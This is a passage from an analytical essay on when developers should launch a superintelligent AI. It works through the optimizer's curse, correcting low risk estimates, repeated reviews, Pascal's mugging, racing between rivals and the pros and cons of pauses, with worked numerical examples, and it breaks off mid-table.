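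The error grows with the number of options. If the options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the one that looks best is overestimated by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a system, each with a true catastrophe probability of 10 percent, and the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 5.4 percent. If the limit for launch were 6 percent, at least one version would qualify about 62 percent of the time, although none should.

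The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ in true value. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, people choose the best one 73 percent of the time and overestimate the value of their choice by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave that overestimate as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) traced to a mistake in their simulation in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

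Shared errors also weaken the optimizer's curse. Suppose two equally good options each have an estimate that is 10 units too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the option with the higher estimate is overrated by 5 units on average. If the errors always match, it is overrated by zero on average. Versions of one AI system probably share many errors, such as a mistaken theory of how the system forms goals. That reduces the curse when the developer chooses among versions, but not when the developer compares launching any of them with never launching, because the shared error affects only the estimates for launching.

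The curse also biases decisions towards options that people understand poorly. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of coins. One box had a reliable label reading 50. The labels on the other nine could be wrong by about 20, and the highest read 60, but each of those boxes held 45 coins, so someone who trusted the labels would choose 45 coins over 50. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu for the general result that when some estimates are much less reliable than others, choosing the highest can predictably mean choosing the wrong option.

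The optimiser's curse will usually bias a launch decision towards launching, because people know less about a world with superintelligence than about next year under present conditions. It can also bias the decision towards delay, since a developer that compares ten safety research plans and picks the most promising will probably overestimate how much safer the delay will make the system.

### Correcting a low estimate

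Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each new estimate with a prior, the estimate made before seeing the new evidence. Suppose the prior risk for systems of this kind is 20 percent and a new assessment of one system gives 5 percent. If the two are equally precise, the corrected estimate is halfway between them, at 12.5 percent. An owner with a risk limit of 10 percent would launch based on the new figure alone, but would wait after correcting it.

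The general formula is

corrected estimate = w × new estimate + (1 − w) × prior

where w = τ² / (τ² + s²). Here τ is the spread (standard deviation) of the true risks around the prior, and s is the spread of the assessment's errors.

| Spread of errors compared with spread of true risks | Weight on the new estimate | Corrected estimate | Decision at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 80% | 8% | Launch |
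| Equal | 50% | 12.5% | Wait |
| Twice as wide | 20% | 17% | Wait |

An unbiased estimate can still need correcting. Unbiased means that if assessors examined a system with a true risk of 5 percent many times, their estimates would average 5 percent. But the owner knows only the estimate, not the true risk. If most systems have risks near 20 percent, an estimate of 5 percent is more likely to come from a system whose risk is higher than that and was underestimated than from one whose risk is lower and was overestimated.

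The exact answer depends on the scale used for averaging. The formula assumes bell-shaped errors, which fit poorly near zero because a probability cannot be negative. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, a common alternative, gives 10.3 percent, barely above the limit, instead of 12.5 percent.

The prior matters more. With a prior of 10 percent, the corrected estimate would be 7.5 percent and the owner would launch. Ben-Haim objects to the method because people often have no good source for the prior, but companies that run many experiments do have one. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that the estimated effects of product changes selected for launch at Meta were often inflated, and they use data from other experiments to correct the estimates. In an earlier paper with the same title, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues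 (2025) warn that such corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior. For superintelligence, nobody has a record of past launches from which to estimate a prior.

The correction may also matter for deciding whether to launch a version even when it doesn't affect which version to choose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates finding the best option from estimating how good it is. If a developer's estimates for ten versions are equally reliable and share one prior, the correction leaves their order unchanged, so the developer can still pick the safest-looking version. But it may show that even this version's risk is above the limit.

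Correcting an estimate moves it toward the prior, which favours delay if the prior is above the acceptable risk limit and launch if it is below. Suppose the limit is 10 percent and the prior is 2 percent. A new estimate of 12 percent falls to 7 percent after correction, so a system that had seemed too dangerous becomes acceptable.

### Twelve reviews and one pass

Suppose a system is too dangerous to launch, but its developer commissions an independent review every month and will launch after the first pass. If each review has a 10 percent chance of passing the system, the chance of at least one pass in a year is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72 percent. Most such systems would therefore be launched within a year, even though each review correctly rejects them nine times out of ten. The same arithmetic applies if twelve developers each make one independent judgement and any of them can launch, a problem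 known as the unilateralist's curse.

The rule favours launch because reviews continue after a failure but stop permanently after a pass. A rule that permanently blocked a system after one failure would favour delay. If safe systems had a 10 percent chance of failing each review, that rule would block 72 percent of them within the year.

One solution is to limit the chance of a wrong pass over the whole year and divide that limit among the reviews. To keep the total below 10 percent, each of the twelve reviews could have at most a 0.83 percent chance of passing a dangerous system. The total stays below 10 percent even if the reviews are not independent, as long as each review's limit holds whatever happened in earlier reviews. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) applies this method to AI systems that repeatedly select improved versions of themselves.

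Stricter reviews need more evidence. Suppose each review runs many independent trials and follows the majority, and each trial wrongly accepts a dangerous system at most a third of the time. The chance that a majority of N trials is wrong is then at most e^(−N/18). By this bound, keeping the total error across twelve reviews to 10 percent takes 18 × ln(12/0.1) trials per review, or 87 after rounding up. That many trials is practical for an automated test but not for a panel of experts.

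Correlated errors make it less likely that a dangerous system passes at least one review. If all reviewers share the same blind spots, the system passes every review or none, so the chance stays at 10 percent however many reviews there are, but twelve passes are then no more reassuring than one. In a mixed case, a dangerous system has a 5 percent chance of having a flaw that no reviewer can see and otherwise a 5.3 percent chance of passing each review. It still passes a single review 10 percent of the time, but its chance of passing at least one of twelve is about 50 percent, compared with 72 percent if the errors were independent.

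Remembering past failures helps more. Suppose safe systems pass 90 percent of reviews and dangerous ones pass 10 percent, and the developer initially thinks a system is equally likely to be either. After a single pass, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to 10 percent. But if the pass followed eleven failures, the system is almost certainly dangerous. A developer that launched only once passes outnumbered failures would launch about 11 percent of dangerous systems, even with unlimited reviews. Bostrom's policy with safety tests avoids the problem in the same way, because the developer's beliefs reflect every earlier result.

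A developer may reply that it has changed the system since the last failure. The old results should count for less if the changes removed the cause of the danger, but they still matter if the changes only removed the behaviour that the reviewers noticed. A reviewer who sees only the new version may not be able to tell which happened.

Repeated testing is useful when evaluators count every result. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) gave models the same prompts many times with unchanged settings. Prompts that had seemed safe after a few attempts often produced occasional failures later, and models with similar scores on ordinary tests had quite different failure rates when tested repeatedly.

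### Tiny probabilities and enormous values

Maximising expected value causes a different problem when an outcome is extremely unlikely but would be extremely good or bad. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will do this, so the expected gain is 100 happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because he wants to maximise expected happy days and puts no upper limit on their value, which leaves him no grounds to refuse.

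Philosophers call a decision theory fanatical if it implies that a tiny chance of a large enough good is always better than a modest good that is certain. Fanaticism could either justify a launch or rule it out. In the earlier example, success is worth 100, catastrophe −400 and never launching zero, so launching is worth 50 at a 10 percent probability of catastrophe. A one in a trillion chance that launching leads to a paradise worth 10^15 units would add 1,000 to the expected value, enough to justify the launch even if catastrophe were otherwise certain. The same chance of an outcome as bad as the paradise is good would rule out the launch, however low the ordinary risk.

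If an owner counts both the paradise and the horror, they cancel only if they are equally likely. If the horror is 10 percent more likely, the expected value falls by 100 units, which is enough to reverse the decision. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within 10 percent, or even to within a factor of a thousand. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows that the problem can arise without magic. Its mugger asks for a drink in a pub and relies on the minute chance that an everyday action affects the long-term future, much as Häggström does in his example of crossing a street.

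Ordinary worries about AI are not cases of Pascal's mugging, where a tiny chance of an enormous outcome dominates the decision. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on some large-scale risks with voting, which people consider reasonable although one vote rarely decides an election. A 10 percent or even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is far larger than the chance that one vote decides an election. In the minimalist model, the size of the future also does not affect the launch threshold.

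Fanaticism is hard to reject outright. Suppose someone would always cut their chance of a good outcome by 1 percent to make it ten times better. Each trade seems sensible. But after 2,000 trades, a person who started with a certain good outcome has about a 1 in 540 million chance of getting anything. To avoid this result, they must refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

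One answer is to put an upper limit on total value, so that no promised benefit can be large enough to outweigh its improbability. But as total value nears the limit, additional people hardly count. Suppose total value cannot exceed 100 and each additional hundred billion happy lives closes half of the remaining gap. The first hundred billion lives are worth 50 units and the tenth hundred billion about 0.1, even though the people are just as happy. A limit on how bad things can get would likewise make the worst disasters count for little more than slightly smaller ones.

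Another approach is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a million. Any cutoff is arbitrary, and small risks add up. Someone who ignored a daily one in two million chance of disaster would accept a total risk of about 0.18 percent over ten years. A developer could also divide a 1 in 100,000 risk into a hundred routes to disaster and dismiss each one. A cutoff therefore has to apply to the total risk of a plan.

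Sceptical priors are a third response to Pascal's mugging. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points to Pascal's remark that he would trust a promise of 20,000 livres much less than one of 100. If credibility falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. In Russell's (2022) continuation of the dialogue, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his expected values, much as the correction for the optimizer's curse does.

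That correction can be very effective. Suppose true values have a bell-shaped distribution around zero with a spread of 1, and the error in any claim is as large as the claim itself. The formula then reduces a claimed value of 10 to about 0.1 and a claimed value of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the larger claim ends up with the smaller estimate. The correction is much weaker if the prior treats enormous values as rare rather than almost impossible.

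A prior can also be too sceptical. Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability of a claim in proportion to the number of people that one person could supposedly affect. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this could penalise claims that are probable enough to take seriously. A developer with a superintelligence ready to launch might really be able to affect 10^16 future people, and it would be absurd to dismiss this because so few people are ever in that position.

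Fanaticism itself favours neither launch nor delay, because the result depends on which remote possibility someone includes. An owner should treat remote possibilities the same way for good and bad outcomes alike, so an owner who ignores a one in a trillion chance of paradise should ignore an equally small chance of horror.

### When no single probability fits the evidence

When the evidence is too weak to support a single probability, even a rough one, an owner can use imprecise probabilities, a set of probabilities that are all compatible with the evidence. One common rule permits any option that is best under at least one probability in the set.

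An imprecise risk estimate can settle the decision on one moral view and leave it open on another. Suppose the evidence supports any catastrophe probability from 5 to 40 percent. For people now alive, if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, launching now is best when the probability is below 18.6 percent. At 40 percent, the best choice is to wait 7.3 years. Any wait up to 7.3 years, including none, is therefore permissible. For humanity's long-run survival, the threshold is 0.9 percent, which is below the whole range, so only waiting is permissible.

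An owner who uses a range of probabilities can go wrong when making several decisions in a row. Suppose the owner begins a five-year safety programme that will reduce the risk only in its last year, then cancels it after one year and launches. Each decision may be permissible by itself, but launching a year earlier would have been better for people now alive at every probability in the range. The owner can avoid this by choosing among complete plans and keeping to the chosen one unless new evidence arrives.

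Ben-Haim's alternative needs no probabilities. The owner states the worst acceptable result and chooses the option whose estimate could be wrong by the most before the result fell below it. For a single option, the measure of robustness is

(estimated value − worst acceptable value) / size of a typical error

Suppose launching has an estimated value of 50 with a typical error of 100, and waiting has an estimated value of 40 with a typical error of 20. An option's robustness is the number of typical errors by which its value can fall short of the estimate and still meet the owner's minimum. An owner who needs at least zero should wait, because waiting has a robustness of 2 and launching only 0.5. If the owner needs more than 37.5, launching is more robust. The method favours better-understood options when the minimum is modest, which will often mean delay, and less-understood options when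 the minimum is high. The owner still has to choose the minimum and judge the typical errors.

An imprecise risk estimate does not, in principle, favour either launch or delay. When both are permissible, choosing between them requires a further criterion, such as a precautionary rule that uses the worst probability in the range. Without one, whoever controls the system can choose the option they already preferred and defend it as consistent with the evidence.

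### When the people who gain produce the number

A developer may want to launch at a risk the public would reject. Suppose success is worth 300 to the developer and 100 to everyone else, while for both, catastrophe is worth −400 and never launching is worth 0. The developer then breaks even at a 43 percent risk of catastrophe (300/700), and everyone else at 20 percent (100/500). Binder's forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish actors should be willing to accept greater risks even if they value their own survival. Bostrom mentions profit, influence and glory as reasons some people may want superintelligence sooner.

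Such a developer could honestly estimate the risk at 30 percent and still want to launch. But if a regulator allows launches only when the estimated risk is below 20 percent, the developer has a reason to produce a lower estimate.

A developer can understate risk without lying. Suppose the true risk is 10 percent, and three defensible methods each give an unbiased estimate of it, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the developer always reports the lowest estimate, it will report about 7.5 percent on average. It might also question bad results more closely than good ones. If it repeats every failed review once but accepts every pass, a dangerous system's chance of passing rises from 10 to 19 percent. With the same starting beliefs and pass rates as before, the chance that a system that passes is dangerous rises from 10 to 16 percent.

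AI companies have selected results in this way when competing for rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. The website let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer. The case shows that companies will select favourable results when the rules allow it, but because the scores measured popularity rather than danger, it is not direct evidence that companies do the same with risk estimates.

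An outsider usually cannot know how many attempts a company has hidden. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate how many there could be before the evidence no longer supports a claim. To apply this to safety, suppose a developer reports a risk of 4 percent against a limit of 10 percent, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the true risk were 10 percent, a single estimate would come out that low only 2.3 percent of the time. The lowest of three independent estimates would do so 6.7 percent of the time, and the lowest of ten about 21 percent. At the usual 5 percent standard of evidence, the result therefore supports the claim that risk is below the limit if the developer reported the lower of two estimates, but not if it reported the lowest of three.

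Hidden attempts distort the result less when they are similar to one another. Yang and Chen find that 27 related versions of a model can require the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely their scores are correlated. They also examined 394 claims that one model outranked the next on a public leaderboard and found that 391 lacked statistical support, even before correcting for hidden attempts. If safety estimates are as noisy, even an honest developer's estimate could be too imprecise to rely on.

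A developer's interests bias its risk estimate towards launch. A regulator that fears blame for a disaster, or a rival that wants to catch up, can bias the estimate towards delay. A reviewer therefore needs to be independent of all three.

Better procedures can limit the problem even if motives stay the same. Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company can test privately, for example to three at a time. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* recommends fixing the criterion in advance, recording every selection and keeping the final evaluation separate from the feedback used to choose a version. A developer could likewise choose its safest version with one set of tests and have outsiders estimate that version's risk with a fresh set. The lucky errors that made the version look safest would not carry over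 to the new estimate unless both sets of tests missed the same dangers. But if the developer could order another fresh set after every failure, it could still fail eleven reviews and pass the twelfth by luck.

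## What changes when rivals can launch too?

In the timing models, a developer that waits can always launch later. A developer with rivals may wait only to have one of them launch first, so it has to compare its own launch with a rival's.

Suppose a successful launch is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and the first launch determines the outcome for everyone. If the developer can wait as long as it wants, waiting is worth 0.9, after allowing for the delay and the remaining risk. Launching today has a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, so it is worth 0.70, and without rivals the developer should wait. Now suppose a rival's system has a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, and the rival will launch first with probability 0.8 if the developer waits. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66, which is less than 0.70, so the developer should launch today.

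The rival has raised the developer's launch threshold from 10 to 34 percent without making anyone's system safer. But waiting is still better if the developer thinks the rival's chance of launching is below two-thirds. It is also better if the developer thinks the rival's system is as safe as its own, because waiting then leads either to the same gamble or to a better one.

Several fairly patient rivals can have the same effect as one impatient rival. If a single rival has a 30 percent chance of launching, waiting is worth 0.81. With five such rivals acting independently, the chance that at least one launches is 83 percent, and the value of waiting falls to 0.65.

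Rivals who all reason this way will all launch early. Suppose two developers each put their own risk at 30 percent and the other's at 40, and each expects the other to launch with probability 0.8. Both launch, and at least one of them is wrong about whose system is safer. If the true risk is 35 percent for both, the expected value is 0.65, when it could have been 0.9 if both had waited. Each developer was right to expect the other to launch, but if each had put the other's chance of launching below two-thirds, both would have waited, and each would have been right to expect that too.

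### Racing at an expected loss

The developers in this example care only about how the launch turns out for the world. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, adds a private prize for winning. Two countries race to launch. The first pays a cost I, and with probability π its system is safe and earns a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise both suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. The payoffs are

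leading: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

following: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both cases, so leading is better whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose the system has a 70 percent chance of being safe, launching costs 10, the prize is 100, a disaster costs each country 1,000 and the follower gets none of the prize. The country that launches first can expect 70 − 300 − 10 = −240, while the follower can expect −300. Each country therefore tries to launch first, even though the leader expects to lose 240 and both would get zero if neither launched. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from about 14 to 443.

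Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country that holds its fire can expect to survive. The possible disaster then counts only against striking first.

Tan's result holds only if each country is certain that its rival will launch if it doesn't. If the rival's chance of launching is q and no launch is worth zero, following is worth −300q, so leading is better only when q is above 80 percent. For a disaster valued at −10,000, q would have to be above 98 percent. So the size of the disaster matters again once there is real doubt about what the rival will do. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a smaller AI disaster, would not slow the race, but that is doubtful if the shock made each country think the other might stop.

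A warning could also speed up the race, because a country that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has more reason to lead the more it fears a catastrophe. Tan calls this extra reason the saviour premium. It equals D times the difference between the two systems' chances of success. If the country's chance is 70 percent and the rival's is 60 percent, the premium is 100, and the country should launch even if the prize is worthless.

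Tan's main remedies change the payoffs. In the example with equally safe systems, holding the leader liable for more than 200 after a disaster would make leading worse than following. But liability cannot deter developers from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. A deposit would fail too, because after extinction it would be worthless to its owner whether or not it was forfeited. A launch fee of more than 60 would work if someone could impose it on every rival.

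Countries could also agree in advance to share the prize. In this example, the follower would need at least 43 percent of it. Enforcement is again the difficulty, because Tan assumes the winner will dominate everyone else, so nobody could force it to share.

### Giving up safety to win

Developers can also compete by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. When μ is high, capability matters more to winning than skipping precautions does.

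All teams have the same enmity (e) towards each other, which measures how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams choose safety level s, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The team also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when

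s = μ / (e × n)

with a maximum of 1. For two teams with μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. For five, it is 80 percent.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, full enmity | 5 teams, full enmity | 2 teams, half enmity | 5 teams, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
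| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The danger is lower when there is less enmity between teams, and usually when there are fewer teams. More surprisingly, it is higher when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak will give up safety to compensate, and a strong team will do the same if it knows that a rival is close behind. Teams without this knowledge cannot adjust in this way.

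In some cases, though, making capabilities public lowers the risk. With two teams, half enmity and μ = 1, the risk is 42 percent if everyone's capability is public and 56 percent if teams know only their own. More teams can also be safer when skill matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and half enmity, with each team knowing only its own capability, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

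*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also finds that being behind makes unsafe work more likely. In a simplified version of its game, two developers commit either to always working safely or to always working unsafely, and a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. If unsafe work has less than a 51.5 percent chance of disaster, the only equilibrium is still for both to work unsafely. Between 51.5 and 92.1 percent, both working safely is also an equilibrium. Developers may therefore work unsafely even when a disaster would ruin only themselves, if the prize is large enough.

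### One company's restraint and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference a rule that applied to every company would make. It uses the earlier scenario in which full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Three companies each choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them have at stake.

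Each company accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the minimum reduction is 0.0825. If a rule slowed all three companies equally, another month of delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of only 0.0025, because the companies as a group bear the whole hazard and gain nothing when one of them takes the prize from another.

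In the race, each company spends 50 percent of its computing power on capability research. The common rule that is best for the companies cuts this share to 0.06 percent, which almost stops the research. Development then takes 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 6 percent. If only one company slows to that level, the other two cut their share from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability falls only to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction under the common rule.

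The probability of catastrophe also rises with the number of companies, from 53 percent with two racing companies to 81 percent with four. Gan cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who similarly find that dividing an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

These figures describe the results of a hypothetical race. They are not evidence that companies are racing this hard, because Gan assumes the 50 percent research share and then chooses κ to produce it. The benefit of a common rule also depends on the assumed danger. If full-speed development had a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the rule would lower that chance by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

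In Gan's model, companies would also slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. In practice, a company could delay publication or keep its best findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever it published.

### Restraint without an agreement

Companies that can watch and respond to each other may sometimes slow down without a binding rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research steadily raises the level of development that is safe, but more slowly than the companies can advance at top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays at or below that level. Above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both companies'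 profits.

In the cooperative strategy, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, companies at the same level advance along the threshold together. If one pulls ahead, the other races to catch up, so the leader cannot expect to keep its advantage. Of the two strategies, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, both are when it is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high.

A hazard that companies would accept could still be terrible for everyone else. Suppose two companies' profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both raced, and by 10 percent if they kept to a threshold that rises half as fast. If they cared only about profits, both would prefer racing unless the hazard rate was above 10 percent a year. At a constant 5 percent, they would race despite a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would be more willing to hold to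 a slower pace if they also counted the harm to society.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of teams' capabilities usually increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use that knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. Companies that keep responding to each other can also use it to detect a breach and respond. Openness should therefore help more during a long series of releases than just before a final launch that nobody could respond to.

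### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can launch too often even if none of them wants a prize. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of altruists who can each take an action that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the action will happen more often than it should, because one person who overrates it is enough to make it happen. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent.

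The decision rule makes a large difference. In the table, each developer also has an assumed 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous.

| Who must agree to a launch | Chance of launching a dangerous system | Chance of launching a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

A majority rule prevents nearly all the dangerous launches and blocks very few safe ones. Requiring unanimity lets one mistaken developer block a safe system. If the developers tend to make the same mistakes, a vote helps much less.

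Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone. Members of a group can discuss the evidence before anyone acts, defer to a group decision, or correct their own judgement for the possibility that they are the outlier. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the person who acts alone to the winner of an auction, who may have paid too much because every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

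Suppose a developer initially thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. After its own assessment finds the system safe, it should put the chance of danger at 10 percent. If one equally reliable developer has found the system dangerous, the chance is 50 percent, and if two have, it is 90 percent. A developer can make this correction only if it knows what the others concluded. A rival that has not launched may have nothing ready, rather than having found the system dangerous. The correction also fails if even one developer refuses to make it, since that developer may well be the one that launches.

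*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support the case for conformity, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. That is a good reason not to require consent for every new idea, but it is weaker evidence about launching a powerful AI system, because the record contains no case in which one person's mistake ended human history.

### When better safety brings a launch forward

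Publishing a safety method may lead a less cautious developer to launch sooner. Binder raised this problem with the minimalist model. A selfish government would replace the yearly risk of human extinction with the yearly risk to itself, which is higher. If it put its yearly chance of being destroyed in a war at 1 percent, and safety work removed 10 percent of the launch risk each year, its launch threshold would be 9 percent, compared with about 1 percent for humanity in the earlier example.

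Suppose the government has a system with a 12 percent risk, and somebody publishes a method that cuts the risk to 8 percent. The government now launches, although humanity would be better off if it waited. Economists call this risk compensation, which means that people take more risk when they are better protected.

Whether the method raises the total risk depends on what would have happened without it. If the government would have kept working until the risk fell to 9 percent, and then launched a little under three years later, the method has lowered the risk from 9 to 8 percent. But if a treaty would have stopped the government during those years, and a more careful project would eventually have launched at 1 percent, the method has raised the risk from 1 to 8 percent.

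Gan finds a partial version of this effect. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and companies kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the companies raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Across the cases with more productive research, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. On these figures, publishing safety methods is still worthwhile, but it achieves more if something also limits speed.

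### How a pause can backfire

A pause can reduce the danger only if it changes what the most dangerous developers do. Bostrom warns that AI development may continue in secret, or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. A pause that exempts national security could move development into the military, with less openness and more emphasis on destructive uses. Even an international agreement could lead to secret programmes, or to conflict if countries accuse each other of cheating.

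A pause may also make later progress more abrupt. If chips and algorithms keep improving while AI training stops, developers will have far more computing power when training resumes. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a two-year pause would leave them with 16 times as much. People would also have had less chance to adapt to weaker systems. A pause that covered chips would reduce this problem but would need much wider controls.

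Bostrom's other worries are political. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it matters. If governments ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, those who warned of one may lose credibility. Campaigning for a pause could also radicalise some supporters, or lead AI companies to unite in opposition and marginalise safety researchers. It might also intensify competition between countries by drawing attention to the technology's value.

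Poorly designed rules could make developers spend time on paperwork without reducing the danger, while strict enforcement could require a powerful system of surveillance and control. A stricter pause is harder to evade but more likely to become oppressive or permanent. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, so his list gives a reason to design a pause carefully but doesn't show that pausing is worse than racing. He also acknowledges that a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, for instance by increasing funding for safety research.

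### Spending a lead on safety

Bostrom considers a pause relatively attractive when a developer that is ahead of its rivals uses some or all of its lead for extra precautions and still launches first. Such a pause needs no new regulator, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up.

The value of a lead depends on how much safety work the developer can do in that time. Suppose the developer in the first example has a six-month lead, and each year of delay reduces the value of a launch by 2.5 percent. If safety work advances in a burst once a system exists, as Bostrom assumes, six months of it would lower the risk from 30 to about 20 percent and raise the value of launching from 0.70 to about 0.79. Using the lead would be worthwhile as long as the rival had less than a 48 percent chance of launching during those six months. If safety work removed only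 10 percent of the risk each year, the gain would be tiny, and a 6 percent chance of a rival launch would cancel it.

The developer therefore needs to know how far ahead it is. Tan argues that reliable monitoring would let a leader stop racing for as long as its rival was technically unable to launch. But the rival could also learn from monitoring that it was about to lose, and might then launch an unsafe system first. Bostrom notes that it is currently unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months.

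People who favour coordinated pauses can reply that such a lead is too short to solve hard safety problems, and that the race to get it may already have increased the danger. Gan's work supports them, finding that restraint by one company achieves only 27 percent of the benefit of a rule that applies to every company. But it does not directly test using a lead for safety work, because the companies start level and the restrained one stays slow even after its rivals pass it.

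A leader could also use its pause to seek an agreement that rivals pause too. Bostrom suggests that if the evidence of danger were strong, a competitor that caught up might agree to stop, perhaps with encouragement from its government. If American and Chinese projects were level, neither could pause alone without falling behind. He thinks the two countries might still agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI computing centres were idle.

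Such an agreement would not have to be perfect. In the first example, waiting becomes better than launching once the rival's chance of launching falls from 80 percent to below 67 percent. If inspections lowered that chance to 20 percent, waiting would be worth 0.84.

Competitors that agree to limit their research may break competition law. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies' profits. A limit on dangerous training runs that left companies free to compete on price would partly answer that objection, but it could still keep newcomers from catching up.

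## Would a fixed limit on risk be a better rule?

The launch thresholds so far come from weighing the chance of catastrophe against the benefits of launching. An owner who distrusts those calculations could use a rule that needs fewer numbers, or could set a maximum risk in advance and refuse to launch any system that exceeds it.

Suppose the owner of a system doesn't know, and no test can show, whether it is already safe, has a flaw that a long programme of safety work would fix, or has a hidden flaw that the work would miss. The work would reduce the value of a successful launch by a fifth, roughly the loss from nine years of delay at Bostrom's yearly death rate of 1 in 40.

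| | Already safe (90%) | Fixable flaw (6%) | Hidden flaw (4%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | −80 | −80 | 82 |
| Wait, then launch | 80 | 80 | −80 | 73.6 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The main rules disagree about what the owner should do.

| Rule | What the owner does | Choice here |
|---|---|---|
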